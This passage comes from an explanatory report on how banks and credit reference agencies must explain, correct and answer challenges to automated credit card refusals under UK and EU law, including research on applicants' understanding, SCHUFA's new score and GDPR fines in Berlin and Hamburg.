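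Counterfactual search can uncover similar oddities. The software changes the applicant's data until the model approves them, and reports the smallest change that works. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ran such a search on the German credit data and found a refused applicant whom the model would have accepted if they had asked for a loan just 38 larger. No lender would want to send a customer that explanation, but it was true of the model and is good evidence that the refusal deserved a second look.

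Applicants may also read more into a counterfactual than it supports. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), people's intuitive interpretations can be wrong for complex models. Someone who hears that they would have passed with 25% card use will naturally assume that they would also pass with 20%, and that a neighbour in a similar position would get similar advice. The first assumption is safe on the invented scorecard, where lower card use never loses points, but the bank has to test it on a complex model.

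### Whether people understand the explanations

The best evidence on UK consumers comes from an online experiment by Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), published as the FCA research note *Credit where credit is due*. The researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults and asked each to judge five fictional credit card decisions as if they were the applicant. For each decision, participants saw the applicant's profile, the result and an explanation, and then accepted or challenged the decision. They knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

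Two of the five decisions were correct: one acceptance and one refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals, each with a different error:

- **Wrong data.** The algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant's profile did not contain.
- **Too much weight on one fact.** The algorithm refused someone solely because of debt collection accounts and ignored their income of £180,000 and low card use.
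- **A missing fact.** The algorithm did not consider that the applicant earned £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four types of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the average for past applicants, but did not show which data mattered. The second showed only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt the application. The third combined the first two but covered only the facts used. The fourth added the exact decision rule.

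The table gives results for the first type, and the difference in percentage points for each of the others.

| Outcome | All available data | Facts used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted too much weight on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted the missing fact | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
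| Identified the most important fact | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but were worse at judging its decisions. The type of explanation made no significant difference for the two correct decisions, which more than 90% of participants in every group accepted. So the fuller explanations specifically made it harder to notice when the algorithm's reasoning was poor.

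Belton and colleagues suggest two causes, but stress that they did not design the experiment to test either. A shorter list may make a wrong entry easier to see. People who see the algorithm's logic may also check whether it followed that logic instead of asking whether the logic made sense. The results for the decision rule support the second idea, since adding the rule to the combined explanation cut the share of people who noticed that the algorithm gave one fact too much weight from 71% to 59%.

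The wording of the rule may have contributed. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the messages, and one rule accepts applicants whose number of debt collection accounts "is less than 0.5", where a bank would presumably write "none". The experiment shows that a rule worded this way did harm, but it is weaker evidence against a clearly written rule.

The results do not show that banks should explain less, because every group received an explanation and even the most successful type gave a good deal of information about the applicant. That type did worst at showing people which fact mattered most, but better at revealing facts that the algorithm had not used. An explanation that covers only the factors behind the score, as most reason statements do, gives the applicant no hint that the bank ignored their income.

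Several features of the experiment limit how far the results apply to real refusals. The researchers used a simplified decision tree and counted a decision as wrong if it differed from their own prediction of missed payments. Success on the missing fact therefore depended partly on whether participants agreed that a very high income should have mattered. Three of the five decisions were wrong, and participants had been warned that errors were possible, so they were probably more suspicious than someone opening a letter from their bank. They also had the correct profile in front of them, whereas a real applicant has to remember or look up their own data.

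Participants also read in the messages that the tool only assisted credit card officers and could not reject an application on its own, so the experiment did not test notices for solely automated refusals. None of its explanations contained a counterfactual.

A smaller study did test counterfactuals, which the CJEU has shown interest in. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants judged loan applications with help from an AI system. Those who received counterfactuals understood the explanations less well than those who saw which facts had mattered, and only six participants described the counterfactuals as helpful and easy to read. But the participants were assessing other people's applications, and a statement of what would have changed the result is probably more useful to the applicant, who can make the change. Still,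 the finding is another reason to give the main facts first.

### A vague explanation and an adequate one

Many banks would send the invented applicant something like this:

> We are sorry that we cannot offer you a credit card at the moment. We considered a range of information, including your credit score and data from a credit reference agency, and your application did not meet our lending criteria.

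If the applicant was using 85% of their card limits and the scorecard's lowest band covers anything under 30%, an adequate paragraph could read as follows.

> Our system refused your application automatically because your credit score was too low. Two things in your credit file lowered it most: you were using 85% of your credit card limits, and the file shows a missed payment in March. Your short time at your address and your recent credit applications also counted against you, but less. If you had been using a quarter or less of your card limits, your score would have been high enough. If the missed payment is a mistake, please tell us and the agency named below. Correcting it would have brought you very close to passing, but would not have been enough on its own. The score does not take your income into account. You can send us evidence of your income, or anything else you want us to consider,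 and ask a person to review the decision.

Both paragraphs are true, but the first would fit anyone with a low score. The applicant can use the second to compare the 85% with their card statements, recognise the missed payment as a mistake, and decide whether to repay debt, dispute the entry or ask for a review. The ICO expects this kind of individual explanation.

The second paragraph also works with whichever ranking the bank prefers, because it names the top two reasons without saying which came first. It does not give the score, the cut-off or any points. "A quarter or less" is accurate without revealing that the band ends at 30%. "About a third" would have been false for someone at 33%, which is outside the band.

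The sentence about income is there because barely half of the participants in the FCA experiment noticed a missing fact, even with the best explanation. Banks may be reluctant to say what their score leaves out, since doing so invites a challenge. But an applicant whose income would have changed an underwriter's mind has a good reason to ask for a review, and most people have no other way of knowing that the score left out their income.

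The paragraph covers only the reasons, so a UK bank would still need to add the agency's contact details and the other items in a refusal notice. It is also untested. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to test their communications where appropriate, and Belton and colleagues' results suggest how to do it. A bank should give readers a version with a wrong entry and see whether they find it. Asking whether they found the letter helpful would probably produce flattering answers.

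## What the credit reference agency must disclose and correct

An applicant who suspects that another lender misreported a payment has to raise this with that lender or the credit reference agency. The agency must show people their file and correct wrong entries, and in some cases must also explain a score it produced.

### What to ask each company

Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* describes how the bank and SCHUFA each referred refused applicants in Germany to the other. Applicants can avoid some of this by asking each company for the information it holds.

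| Question | Bank | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Did a score, a policy rule or an underwriter cause the refusal? | Can answer | Usually does not know |
| Which score did the agency send? | Can answer if it kept the score | Can answer if it kept the score |
| Why was the agency's score low? | Only if the agency supplied reasons | Can answer |
| Why was the bank's own score low? | Can answer | Usually does not know |
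| What is in the file, and who reported it? | Knows only what it received | Can answer |
| Is a particular entry correct? | Knows only about its own accounts | Can find out from the company that reported it |

Giving the agency the bank's name and the date of the application helps it explain the right score, because an agency may send out several scores for the same person.

### When the agency must explain its score

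In the EU, under the SCHUFA Holding ruling, an agency must explain its score to the applicant if the bank drew strongly on it. The agency and the company that used its score can both be responsible for the same refusal, as in an Austrian case described by the data protection blog datenschutz notizen. An energy supplier confirmed a consumer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had been involved. In September 2025 it held that both the supplier and KSV1870, the agency whose score had been decisive, had made automated decisions and breached their transparency duties.

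The supplier could still justify its decision as necessary for a contract, but KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer. The authority therefore prohibited KSV1870 from calculating the consumer's scores for automated decisions without their consent.

In October 2026, Germany's BGH held that a score is presumed to have caused a refusal that soon follows it. Pfitzer explains in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (2026) that this presumption also covers a refusal by a company affiliated with the one that received the score. The BGH expressly departed from stricter rulings by several higher regional courts, including those in Nuremberg and Munich. It also rejected an argument based on banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight they give the score in practice. SCHUFA can still rebut the presumption, but it will probably need the bank to tell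 it what caused the refusal.

In October 2023, SCHUFA sent the claimant in the leading case a letter listing every score it had sent out about him in the previous twelve months, with ratings from "++" to "–" for kinds of data such as earlier payment problems. The scores sent to one bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why. According to Pfitzer, the BGH considered such a letter inadequate where the score amounts to an automated decision. SCHUFA would have to explain how it arrived at the ratings, how it weighted the kinds of data against each other, and why the scores differed so much. This goes further than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the CJEU did not say whether an explanation must include weights.

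The letter also gave a "base score" of 20.22%, which SCHUFA says it calculates only to inform the consumer. If that is true, no company relied on it and the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of it. A refused applicant should therefore ask about the score SCHUFA sent to the bank.

taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026) points out that the rulings concern SCHUFA's old score and the law before Germany's scoring reform. The presumption should still matter for newer scores, because the BGH based it on the principle that people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice, and not on how the old score worked.

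Since 20 November 2026, German applicants have had another route. Section 37a(4) of the Federal Data Protection Act, as worded in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), requires a company that produces scores to disclose on request:

- the personal data and criteria it used;
- the relative weights of the categories of criteria, and of the individual criteria, that affect the score most strongly;
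- how much the particular score can tell a lender;
- the scores it produced and who received them.

The company must keep this information for a year. Anyone who has to sue for it would be wise to spell out what they want to know instead of copying the statute into the claim. The new section refers to the criteria that influence a score "most strongly" and to the score's "informative value" (*Aussagekraft*), and the BGH found the same German expressions too vague in the Dresden court's order.

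### Requesting the file from a UK agency

A UK applicant can get their file with an access request under Article 15 of the UK GDPR. Section 13 of the Data Protection Act 2018, *Obligations of credit reference agencies* (2018), limits the agency's duty to data about the applicant's financial standing, unless the applicant indicates that they want more. A request for "my data" may therefore return only the credit file and leave out any data the agency holds for other purposes, such as marketing or identity checks. The applicant can remove the limit by asking for "all personal data you hold about me, not only data about my financial standing".

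The same section requires the agency to enclose a statement of the person's right under section 159 of the Consumer Credit Act to have wrong information corrected.

Some entries may be correct but too old to remain on file. CPAG tells advisers that a credit account normally stays on file until six years after the customer pays it off. A default stays for six years from the date the lender registered it, and the record of a lender's search stays for two years. An applicant should therefore check the dates as well as the amounts.

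The agency's reply to an access request may not include a score. CPAG also says that agencies do not keep people's credit scores, which is surprising because they sell scores to lenders. They may calculate some scores when a lender asks and not store them. An access request covers only data that the company holds, so the applicant may have to get the score from the bank and then ask the agency what produced it. UK law has no equivalent of Germany's one-year storage rule for scores.

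An agency that holds the score must disclose it. It may also have to explain the logic behind the score, depending on whether UK courts would treat the score as the agency's own automated decision, which is not yet settled.

### Who still uses section 158

Section 158 of the *Consumer Credit Act 1974* once gave individuals access to their credit files. Since 2000, individuals have used data protection law instead, and section 158 now serves two other groups:

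- partnerships of two or three people, as long as at least one partner is not a company;
- other unincorporated bodies, such as a club, unless all their members are companies.

Two plumbers in partnership would use section 158 to get the firm's file, whereas a plumber trading alone would use Article 15. The partnership must apply in writing, pay £2 and give the details the agency reasonably needs to find the file. *The Consumer Credit (Credit Reference Agency) Regulations 2000* (2000) give the agency seven working days to reply. A lender has the same period to name the agencies it consulted after receiving a written request under section 157(1). If the agency holds no file, it must say so but can keep the £2.

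Under section 160, the FCA can let an agency give businesses in these groups selected information instead of the full file if full disclosure would harm the agency's service to its customers and the restriction would probably not harm the businesses. A dissatisfied business has 28 days to complain to the FCA, which can obtain the whole file and decide what to pass on. The CJEU later set out a similar procedure for trade secrets, in which a regulator reads information that the applicant may not see.

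Some agencies that hold data on small firms fall outside the 1974 Act's definition of a credit reference agency. Regulation 15 of the small business credit information rules, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Access to and correction of information for individuals and small firms*, extends section 13 and sections 157 to 160 to such agencies if they are "designated".

### Correcting an entry under section 159

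Suppose an applicant paid their credit card on time in March, but their file shows a missed payment. Section 159 lets them dispute the entry in five steps:

1. **Get the file from the agency.** The right belongs to someone to whom the agency has given information under Article 15 or section 158. An applicant who learned of the entry from the bank should therefore request the file first.
2. **Send a notice.** The applicant tells the agency to remove or amend the entry. They must consider it incorrect and think that it is likely to harm them if it stays. A refusal letter that mentions the missed payment is good evidence of harm.
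3. **Wait up to 28 days for the answer.** The agency must say whether it has removed the entry, amended it or done nothing. If it has amended the entry, it must send a copy of the new version.
4. **Require a notice of correction.** Unless the agency has removed the entry, the applicant has 28 days from receiving the answer to send their own text of up to 200 words and require the agency to add it to the file. If the agency never answered, the applicant's 28 days start when the agency's 28 days end.
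5. **Wait up to 28 days for confirmation.** The agency must say that it intends to add the text, unless it plans to apply to the relevant authority.

If the agency receives the first notice on 1 June and both sides use all the time they have, it must answer by 29 June, the applicant must send their text by 27 July, and the agency must confirm by 24 August. An applicant who wants to reapply soon should not wait for each deadline.

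The relevant authority is the Information Commissioner for individuals and the FCA for partnerships and other unincorporated bodies. The agency can apply to the authority if the proposed text of the notice of correction seems incorrect, defamatory, frivolous, scandalous or otherwise unsuitable. If the agency has not confirmed in time, the applicant can apply, and must identify the entry, explain why it is wrong and how it is likely to harm them, and say when they served the notice. An agency that applies must enclose the file, the proposed text and the correspondence, and give its grounds for objecting. The authority can make whatever order it thinks fit, and disobeying that order is an offence.

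Once the text is on the file, the agency must include a copy whenever it supplies information "included in or based on" the disputed entry. That wording seems to cover a score calculated from the entry, so the agency should send the text even to a bank that buys only the score.

An applicant can add a notice of correction of up to 200 words to their credit file, but it does not change their score. A scorecard gives a missed payment the same points with or without a notice, so the notice helps only if a person at the bank reads it. It is therefore a fallback for an applicant who cannot get the entry removed.

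### Rectification under Article 16

Article 16 of both the UK GDPR and the EU GDPR gives people a separate right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. UK applicants can use this right alongside section 159, while EU applicants have only Article 16 and any national rules.

| | Section 159 (UK) | Article 16 (UK GDPR and EU GDPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The agency | Any controller, including the agency, the lender that reported the entry and the bank that refused |
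| Condition | The applicant considers the entry incorrect and likely to harm them | The data are inaccurate or incomplete |
| Need to obtain the file first | Yes | No |
| Time for an answer | 28 days | Without undue delay and normally within one month, which the controller can extend by two |
| Use of the data during the dispute | No restriction | Article 18 lets the person demand a restriction while the controller checks accuracy |
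| If the data are correct but misleading | No clear right to add a text | A supplementary statement, if the data are incomplete |
| Telling others about a correction | No express duty to tell earlier recipients | Article 19 requires the controller to tell each recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |

The advantage of section 159 is that the applicant writes the text and the agency has to circulate it, without anyone first deciding who is right. Article 16 is broader, and Articles 18 and 19 make it more useful after a refusal. If the agency corrects the March payment, it must normally tell the bank that received the wrong entry. None of these articles requires the bank to score the application again, so the applicant has to ask for that.

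Article 16 also suits someone who missed a payment only because they were in hospital. They could argue that the entry is incomplete without the reason, although an agency might reply that a payment record is complete once it shows the payment was late. Section 159 is a poor fit because it requires them to consider the entry incorrect.

A UK applicant can cite both provisions in one letter. The letter should include the account number, the month, what the entry should show, and proof such as a bank statement.

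A score is harder to correct than an entry because it is a prediction. Someone with a 20% risk of default will usually not default, so always having paid on time does not by itself show that an applicant's low score was wrong. The applicant has a better case if the agency used wrong data or miscalculated the score. Correcting the data should then lead to a new score.

### When another lender caused the error

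In the example, the card issuer reported the missed payment, the agency stored it and the bank used it. All three are controllers, so each has its own duty to keep its data accurate:

- **The card issuer** must correct its own records and tell the agency. It knows when the payment arrived, so it is often the quickest place to start.
- **The agency** must deal with the dispute about its file. It will usually have to ask the card issuer for evidence, but it cannot answer merely that the applicant should contact the issuer.
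- **The bank** must correct its own copy once it learns of the error. It cannot change the agency's file.

The applicant should write to the card issuer and the agency at the same time. If only the agency changes the entry, the issuer's next routine update could bring the error back.

A borrower and lender may agree that money was unpaid but disagree about whether the lender was entitled to record a default. CPAG points to principles that the Information Commissioner and the credit industry drew up for reporting arrears, payment arrangements and defaults. These can help an applicant show that an entry was made too early or is of the wrong type.

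In Germany, section 37a(3) now limits which unpaid debts an agency may count in a score. One permitted category is an undisputed debt for which the debtor received at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and a warning that an agency might take the debt into account. A customer who disputes a bill in time keeps it out of this category, but the debt may still count under another one, for example if a court has confirmed it.

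The company that reported the data may also face a claim for compensation. In the BGH's *Haftung bei Verstoß gegen die Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2025), a phone customer sought compensation for non-material damage because the operator had passed personal data to SCHUFA. The BGH left the lower court's judgment in place.

### What the agencies disclose about their scores

The UK agencies' joint notice describes their profiling only in general terms. A guide score may show an applicant that their file has improved or got worse, but neither the notice nor the guide score explains the score that a particular bank received.

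SCHUFA has gone much further. According to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, it introduced a new score on 17 March 2026. The score runs from 100 to 999 points, and SCHUFA says that people can calculate their own by adding up the points for its twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score.

SCHUFA's *Age of the oldest credit card* gives the points for one of the criteria:

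| Age of the oldest credit card | Points |
|---|---|
| No credit card | 24 |
| Under six months | 0 |
| Over six months | 14 |
| One year | 23 |
| Five years | 59 |
| Ten years | 74 |
| Fifteen years or more | 81 |

Someone who gets their first credit card therefore loses 24 points immediately and is still one point worse off a year later. No applicant could work this out from a general statement that a long credit history helps. Another criterion, the age of the oldest bank contract, is worth up to 69 points, and a customer reaches that maximum after 20 years.

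The published points largely meet the duty to explain this score to someone refused credit because of it. Together with the person's own data, they show which facts the agency used and how much each one affected the score. That is close to what the court's expert wanted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and more than the CJEU expressly required. The applicant would still need the bank to explain its cut-off and any other grounds for the refusal.

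However, the bank may have used a different score. According to SCHUFA's *are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, around 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores had switched to the new one, including only eight of its 100 largest score customers. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to have switched by the end of 2026, and it has given companies until the end of 2028. Its statement that people and companies see the same score is therefore true only for companies that have switched.

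If a bank used one of the older scores, the new score's points do not explain the refusal, however clear they are. Using them to explain it would repeat the mistake in CK's case, where the explanation did not match the result behind the refusal. The first question for SCHUFA is therefore which version of the score it sent the bank.

| Disclosure | Does it explain the profile the bank used? |
|---|---|
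| UK guide score | No, because the bank normally used another score |
| UK agencies' joint notice | No, because it describes profiling in general |
| Copy of a UK credit file | Partly, because it shows the data but not how they affected the score |
| SCHUFA's new score, if the bank used it | Largely, as far as the agency's part is concerned |
| SCHUFA's new score, if the bank used an older one | No |

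The new score may also have to change. Consumers complained in spring 2026 that moving house lowered their scores, and section 37a has since barred the use of address data for scores that rely on its exception. It is debatable whether time spent at an address counts as address data. If it does, SCHUFA would need a different calculation for those scores, and anyone refused before the change would need an explanation of the version used at the time.

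### Complaints and the evidence on errors

Consumers have found the new score less clear than SCHUFA's description suggests. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. Several people said their rating had fallen when SCHUFA introduced the new score, although their finances had not changed. One had a score of 695 despite having no debts and more than €300,000 available.

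SCHUFA calculates its score from the information it stores, and the new German law bars the use of payments into and out of bank accounts. A person's savings may therefore have no effect, however relevant they seem. The complaint does not prove that the score was wrong, but it shows that people can see how many points they received and still not accept that the criteria make sense.

The legal duties are clearer in other cases. One man said that SCHUFA would correct the recorded age of his address only if he supplied an official certificate, which he had to pay for, and that it did not tell him where the data had come from. SCHUFA can ask for evidence, but Article 15 entitles people to any available information about the source of their data. Another man wrote in early April and had received no answer by 3 May, so the one-month limit for replying had only just passed, if at all.

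vzbv says that its cases cannot show how common such problems are, because advisers select particularly striking ones for detailed reports. An earlier position paper by vzbv also described bad scores that consumers attributed to false or disputed data, but complaints to a consumer organisation cannot provide an error rate.

On a larger scale, the Austrian digital rights group noyb coordinated access requests to the agency CRIF by 2,440 people and examined more than 40,000 records of enquiries, in which CRIF had sent out over 28,000 scores, according to datenschutz notizen. noyb concluded that people often could not trace where their data came from and that explanations of the scoring were inadequate. These findings do not show how many entries were wrong. noyb campaigns against such scoring, and the participants may not be typical of everyone in CRIF's files.

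Official information does not fill the gap. When members of the German parliament asked what personal data agencies store that they do not need for assessing creditworthiness, the federal government said it knew only what was already public. The FCA found differences between the UK agencies' files, but these do not give an error rate, since a lender might not report to all three agencies.

The ICO's *Credit*, a guide for the public, warns that incorrect or outdated information could lead to an unfair refusal. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, so if just 1% of files contained a harmful error, 680,000 people would be affected. Checking a file is usually free, and a single wrong entry can be enough to put an applicant below the cut-off, so a refused applicant has good reason to check theirs whatever the true error rate is.

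## Challenging the refusal and the penalties for failing to explain it

An applicant who thinks a bank was wrong to refuse them a credit card can ask it to reconsider. If that fails, they can complain to an ombudsman or a data protection authority, or go to court. None of these will normally make the bank issue the card, but a challenge can get incorrect data corrected, the application reconsidered or the refusal properly explained. Two German authorities have imposed large fines on companies that did not properly explain automated credit card refusals.

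### The rights to respond, obtain a review and contest the decision

If a bank relies on the contract or consent ground for a solely automated decision, Article 22(3) of the EU GDPR requires it to give the person at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a national law instead, such as Germany's section 37a, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

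Article 22C(2)(b) to (d) of the UK GDPR lists almost the same rights, but the first is worded as making "representations". These provisions apply whichever lawful basis the bank uses.

The three rights overlap, and the ICO expects people to use them together. Making representations means giving the bank facts or arguments, including information it may have missed. Contesting the decision means objecting to the result. An applicant could write one letter that encloses a payslip, asks for a person to review the refusal and says why the decision was wrong.

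In the UK, the bank must act on such a request without undue delay and within one month of receiving it, according to the ICO's draft guidance. It can take two more months under the same conditions as for an access request. Article 12(3) of the EU GDPR sets the same limits.

A UK applicant refused by an underwriter has none of these rights and would have to make an ordinary complaint, whereas an EU consumer can often request a review under the Consumer Credit Directive.

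### What makes a review real

The ICO says that human intervention must involve a review that could change the decision, and that it cannot be "tokenistic". Its draft then recommends several features:

- The reviewer has the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- They can see all the relevant data and original facts that the system used.
- They consider any new evidence from the applicant as well as the old data.
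- They have enough training to understand the system's outputs, limitations and risks.
- The bank keeps a record of how they reviewed the decision.

A reviewer needs the data to assess the refusal and the authority to depart from the score. A screen showing only "score 580, decline" does not provide that data, and access to the whole file is not enough if the reviewer must follow the score. Routine spot checks do not qualify as this kind of review, because the applicant must be able to start it.

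Banks can reasonably object to letting reviewers override scorecards freely. Scorecards treat similar cases alike, and staff who override them may favour articulate applicants or approve bad risks. A bank can reduce this problem with written criteria for overrides, for example on how much weight to give a recent pay rise. The review is still genuine if the reviewer can apply those criteria and change the result.

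The ICO also recommends that organisations monitor what happens in reviews. If reviewers regularly reverse refusals, the scorecard may be at fault, and the same fault may have affected applicants who never asked for a review.

It is unclear whether a bank must give reasons for the decision it makes after a review. A reviewer might accept that the score was wrong but still refuse the card because of the applicant's monthly budget. The bank could then argue that Article 22C no longer requires it to explain, because a person has now made the decision. The ICO's chapter on the safeguards does not expressly require reasons for the outcome of a review. The applicant could reply that the right to contest a decision means little if the bank can replace one unexplained refusal with another. It is sensible for applicants to ask for the reviewer's reasons in their original request.

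### Reviewing a disputed missed payment

The applicant with the invented scorecard scored 580 against a cut-off of 620, partly because their file showed a missed payment in March. They send the bank a statement showing that they paid on time, and ask for a review. A reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. Find the application, the agency's data, the scorecard version and the policy rules from the day of the refusal.
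2. Compare the statement with the entry. If the money left the applicant's account on time but may have reached the card issuer late, ask for the issuer's statement as well.
3. Correct the bank's own copy of the data and recalculate the score. It rises to 615, still five points short.
4. Consider what the score leaves out or what has changed, such as the applicant's income or a card balance they have since repaid.
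5. Approve or refuse the application, subject to any remaining checks on fraud and affordability.
6. Record the evidence and the reasons, and tell the applicant the result.

A clerk who can only rerun the scorecard would stop after the third step and refuse again. A reviewer with real authority might decide that five points do not matter for someone with a high, stable income. If the applicant has also repaid enough to reach the middle band for card use, their new score is 645 and they pass the cut-off anyway. The reviewer may still refuse after considering all this, and that would not show that the review was a sham.

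The applicant should send their proof to the bank without waiting for the credit reference agency. A UK agency can take 28 days to answer a dispute under section 159, so a reviewer who waited for the answer would have almost no time to meet the one-month limit.

### What each complaint route can achieve

| Route | What it can order | Can it make the bank lend? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the bank | Nothing, but the bank can explain, correct its data, reconsider or pay compensation | The bank can choose to lend |
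| Financial Ombudsman Service (UK) | Compensation, and steps such as reconsidering the application | It can direct a bank to take steps, but does not normally replace the bank's lending decision with its own |
| Supervisory authority (UK and EU) | An answer to an access request, correction of data, changes to the processing or a ban on it, and fines | No |
| Court (UK and EU) | Compliance with data protection law, and compensation | No, because data protection law gives no right to credit |

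A UK applicant refused credit because of their ethnic origin, for example, can bring a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010, whether or not the bank explained the refusal properly.

### Complaining to the lender

Since 19 June 2026, UK organisations have had a statutory duty to deal with data protection complaints. Section 103 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added it to the Data Protection Act 2018 as sections 164A and 164B. The organisation must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, then investigate and respond without undue delay, according to Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework*.

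The Act sets no fixed deadline for the final answer, so an applicant should not rely on this duty alone. One letter can make three requests with different time limits:

| What the UK applicant asks for | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| A review of a solely automated refusal | Act within one month, or up to three if it can justify an extension |
| An investigation of a data protection complaint | Acknowledge within 30 days and respond without undue delay |
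| An answer to a complaint under FCA rules | Normally send a final response within eight weeks |

The letter should say that it makes all three. Otherwise a bank could log it as a general complaint and take eight weeks over a review due in one month.

It is less clear whether people must complain to the organisation before going to the ICO. In *Handling data protection complaints under the DUAA*, Som interprets the new right as requiring this. But Article 77 of the UK GDPR gives everyone a right to complain to the Commissioner and does not mention an earlier complaint to the organisation. In practice it is better to write to the bank first, because the ICO is less likely to look closely at a problem the organisation is already dealing with.

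### The Financial Ombudsman Service

If a UK bank rejects the complaint or does not send a final response within eight weeks, the applicant can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers. They normally have six months from the bank's final response to do so. A refused applicant qualifies even if they have never been a customer of the bank. The service also handles complaints about credit reference agencies.

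The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, considering the law, the FCA's rules, industry codes and good practice as well as data protection. An applicant cannot sue a bank for breaching the Consumer Duty as such, but the ombudsman can take a breach into account. The same is true of a bank's own promise to explain refusals, so the ombudsman is especially useful to applicants refused by an underwriter.

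The ombudsman generally accepts that lenders can use their commercial judgement to decide whom to lend to, so a complaint that the cut-off is too high is unlikely to succeed. A complaint has better prospects if the lender used someone else's data, broke its own policy, ignored evidence or gave a misleading reason. The remedy might be a fresh assessment or compensation for the trouble caused.

The ombudsman's final decision binds the bank if the applicant accepts it. Accepting it usually also prevents the applicant from suing over the same complaint, so someone with a large financial loss should get advice first.

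The Consumer Credit Directive requires EU countries to provide out-of-court procedures for consumer credit disputes. Each country has its own complaint bodies, and their powers differ.

### The supervisory authority

A person can complain to the supervisory authority under Article 77 of the EU or UK GDPR. The authority can order the bank to answer an access request, correct data or change the way it makes decisions, but it cannot award compensation. The maximum fine for breaching people's data protection rights is €20 million in the EU and £17.5 million in the UK, or 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

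EU authorities have limited freedom to take no action on a complaint. In *UF v Land Hessen* (2023), which also concerned SCHUFA, the CJEU held that they must handle complaints with all due diligence. It described the complaints procedure as a mechanism that can effectively protect people's rights, rather than as a petition. In *TR v Land Hessen* (2024), it held that an authority that finds a breach may decline to impose a fine or another measure only in exceptional cases, for example where the company has already remedied the breach and made sure that it will not recur.

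### The Berlin fine

The best example of what an authority can do is a fine that Berlin's data protection authority (BlnBDI) imposed and described in its *Jahresbericht 2023*. A man applied for a credit card through a bank's automated system, which collected his personal details, income and occupation. The system combined his answers with outside data and rejected his application without giving a specific reason. He doubted the result because he had a good SCHUFA score and a high regular income.

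The applicant asked the bank to explain the refusal. It gave him general information about its scoring procedure that did not relate to his case, and would not say why it considered him a poor credit risk. Because he did not know which data and criteria had led to the refusal, he could not sensibly contest it. He complained to the authority.

The authority fined the bank €300,000 for breaching three duties under the EU GDPR:

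- to process personal data transparently (Article 5(1)(a));
- to give meaningful information about the logic involved in response to an access request (Article 15(1)(h));
- to provide safeguards for an automated decision (Article 22(3), read with Article 22(2)(a)).

The last reference suggests that the authority accepted the contract ground for the decision. It penalised the bank for how it treated the applicant afterwards, not for automating the refusal. A bank with a lawful system can therefore still receive a large fine over its letters to refused applicants.

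The authority raised the fine particularly because the bank had a high turnover and had deliberately designed its application and information processes in this way, so the poor answer was not one employee's mistake. It reduced the fine because the bank admitted the breach, had already changed its processes and announced further improvements. The bank cooperated fully and accepted the fine.

The authority did not name the bank, but Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies it as Deutsche Kreditbank and dates the fine to 31 May 2023.

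The authority considers that a bank must tell the applicant the decisive reasons for a refusal, with specific information about the data, the factors in the decision and the criteria for refusal in that case. The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, almost two years later, supports the authority's main point.

Such fines are rare even in Berlin. The authority received 5,537 complaints or requests for advice in 2023, according to BlnBDI's *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024). The authority issued 139 reprimands and two orders. Its fines against private organisations totalled €549,410, and the bank's fine made up more than half of that.

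### The Hamburg fine

On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's authority announced a larger fine of €492,000 against a finance company (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025). The company had used automated decisions to refuse several customers' credit card applications, although the customers had good credit standing. When they asked for reasons, the company did not adequately fulfil its duties to inform them and give them access to information.

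The release does not name the company, quote its answers or list the articles it breached. But it mentions the duty to explain the logic involved in reply to an access request, so Article 15(1)(h) was probably among those breached, as it was in Berlin.

The authority reduced the fine substantially because the company had cooperated fully and made considerable efforts to improve how it handled such requests, both during the investigation and during the proceedings on the fine. The company accepted the decision.

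Thomas Fuchs, who heads the authority, said that companies that systematically fail to respond properly to such requests should face a noticeable penalty. In his view, an organisation that uses software to make decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons for them clearly. The fine accounted for nearly two-thirds of the roughly €775,000 that the authority had imposed by then in 2025.

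Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025), a law firm's commentary, presents the case as illustrating the CJEU's rulings in *SCHUFA Holding* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. This reading fits the facts, but the authority's release mentions neither ruling.

Because both companies accepted their fines, no court tested the authorities' reasoning. Neither authority reports that the refused customers received a card or any money. A complaint of this kind can change how a company treats later applicants but do little for the person who complained.

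### Enforcement in the UK

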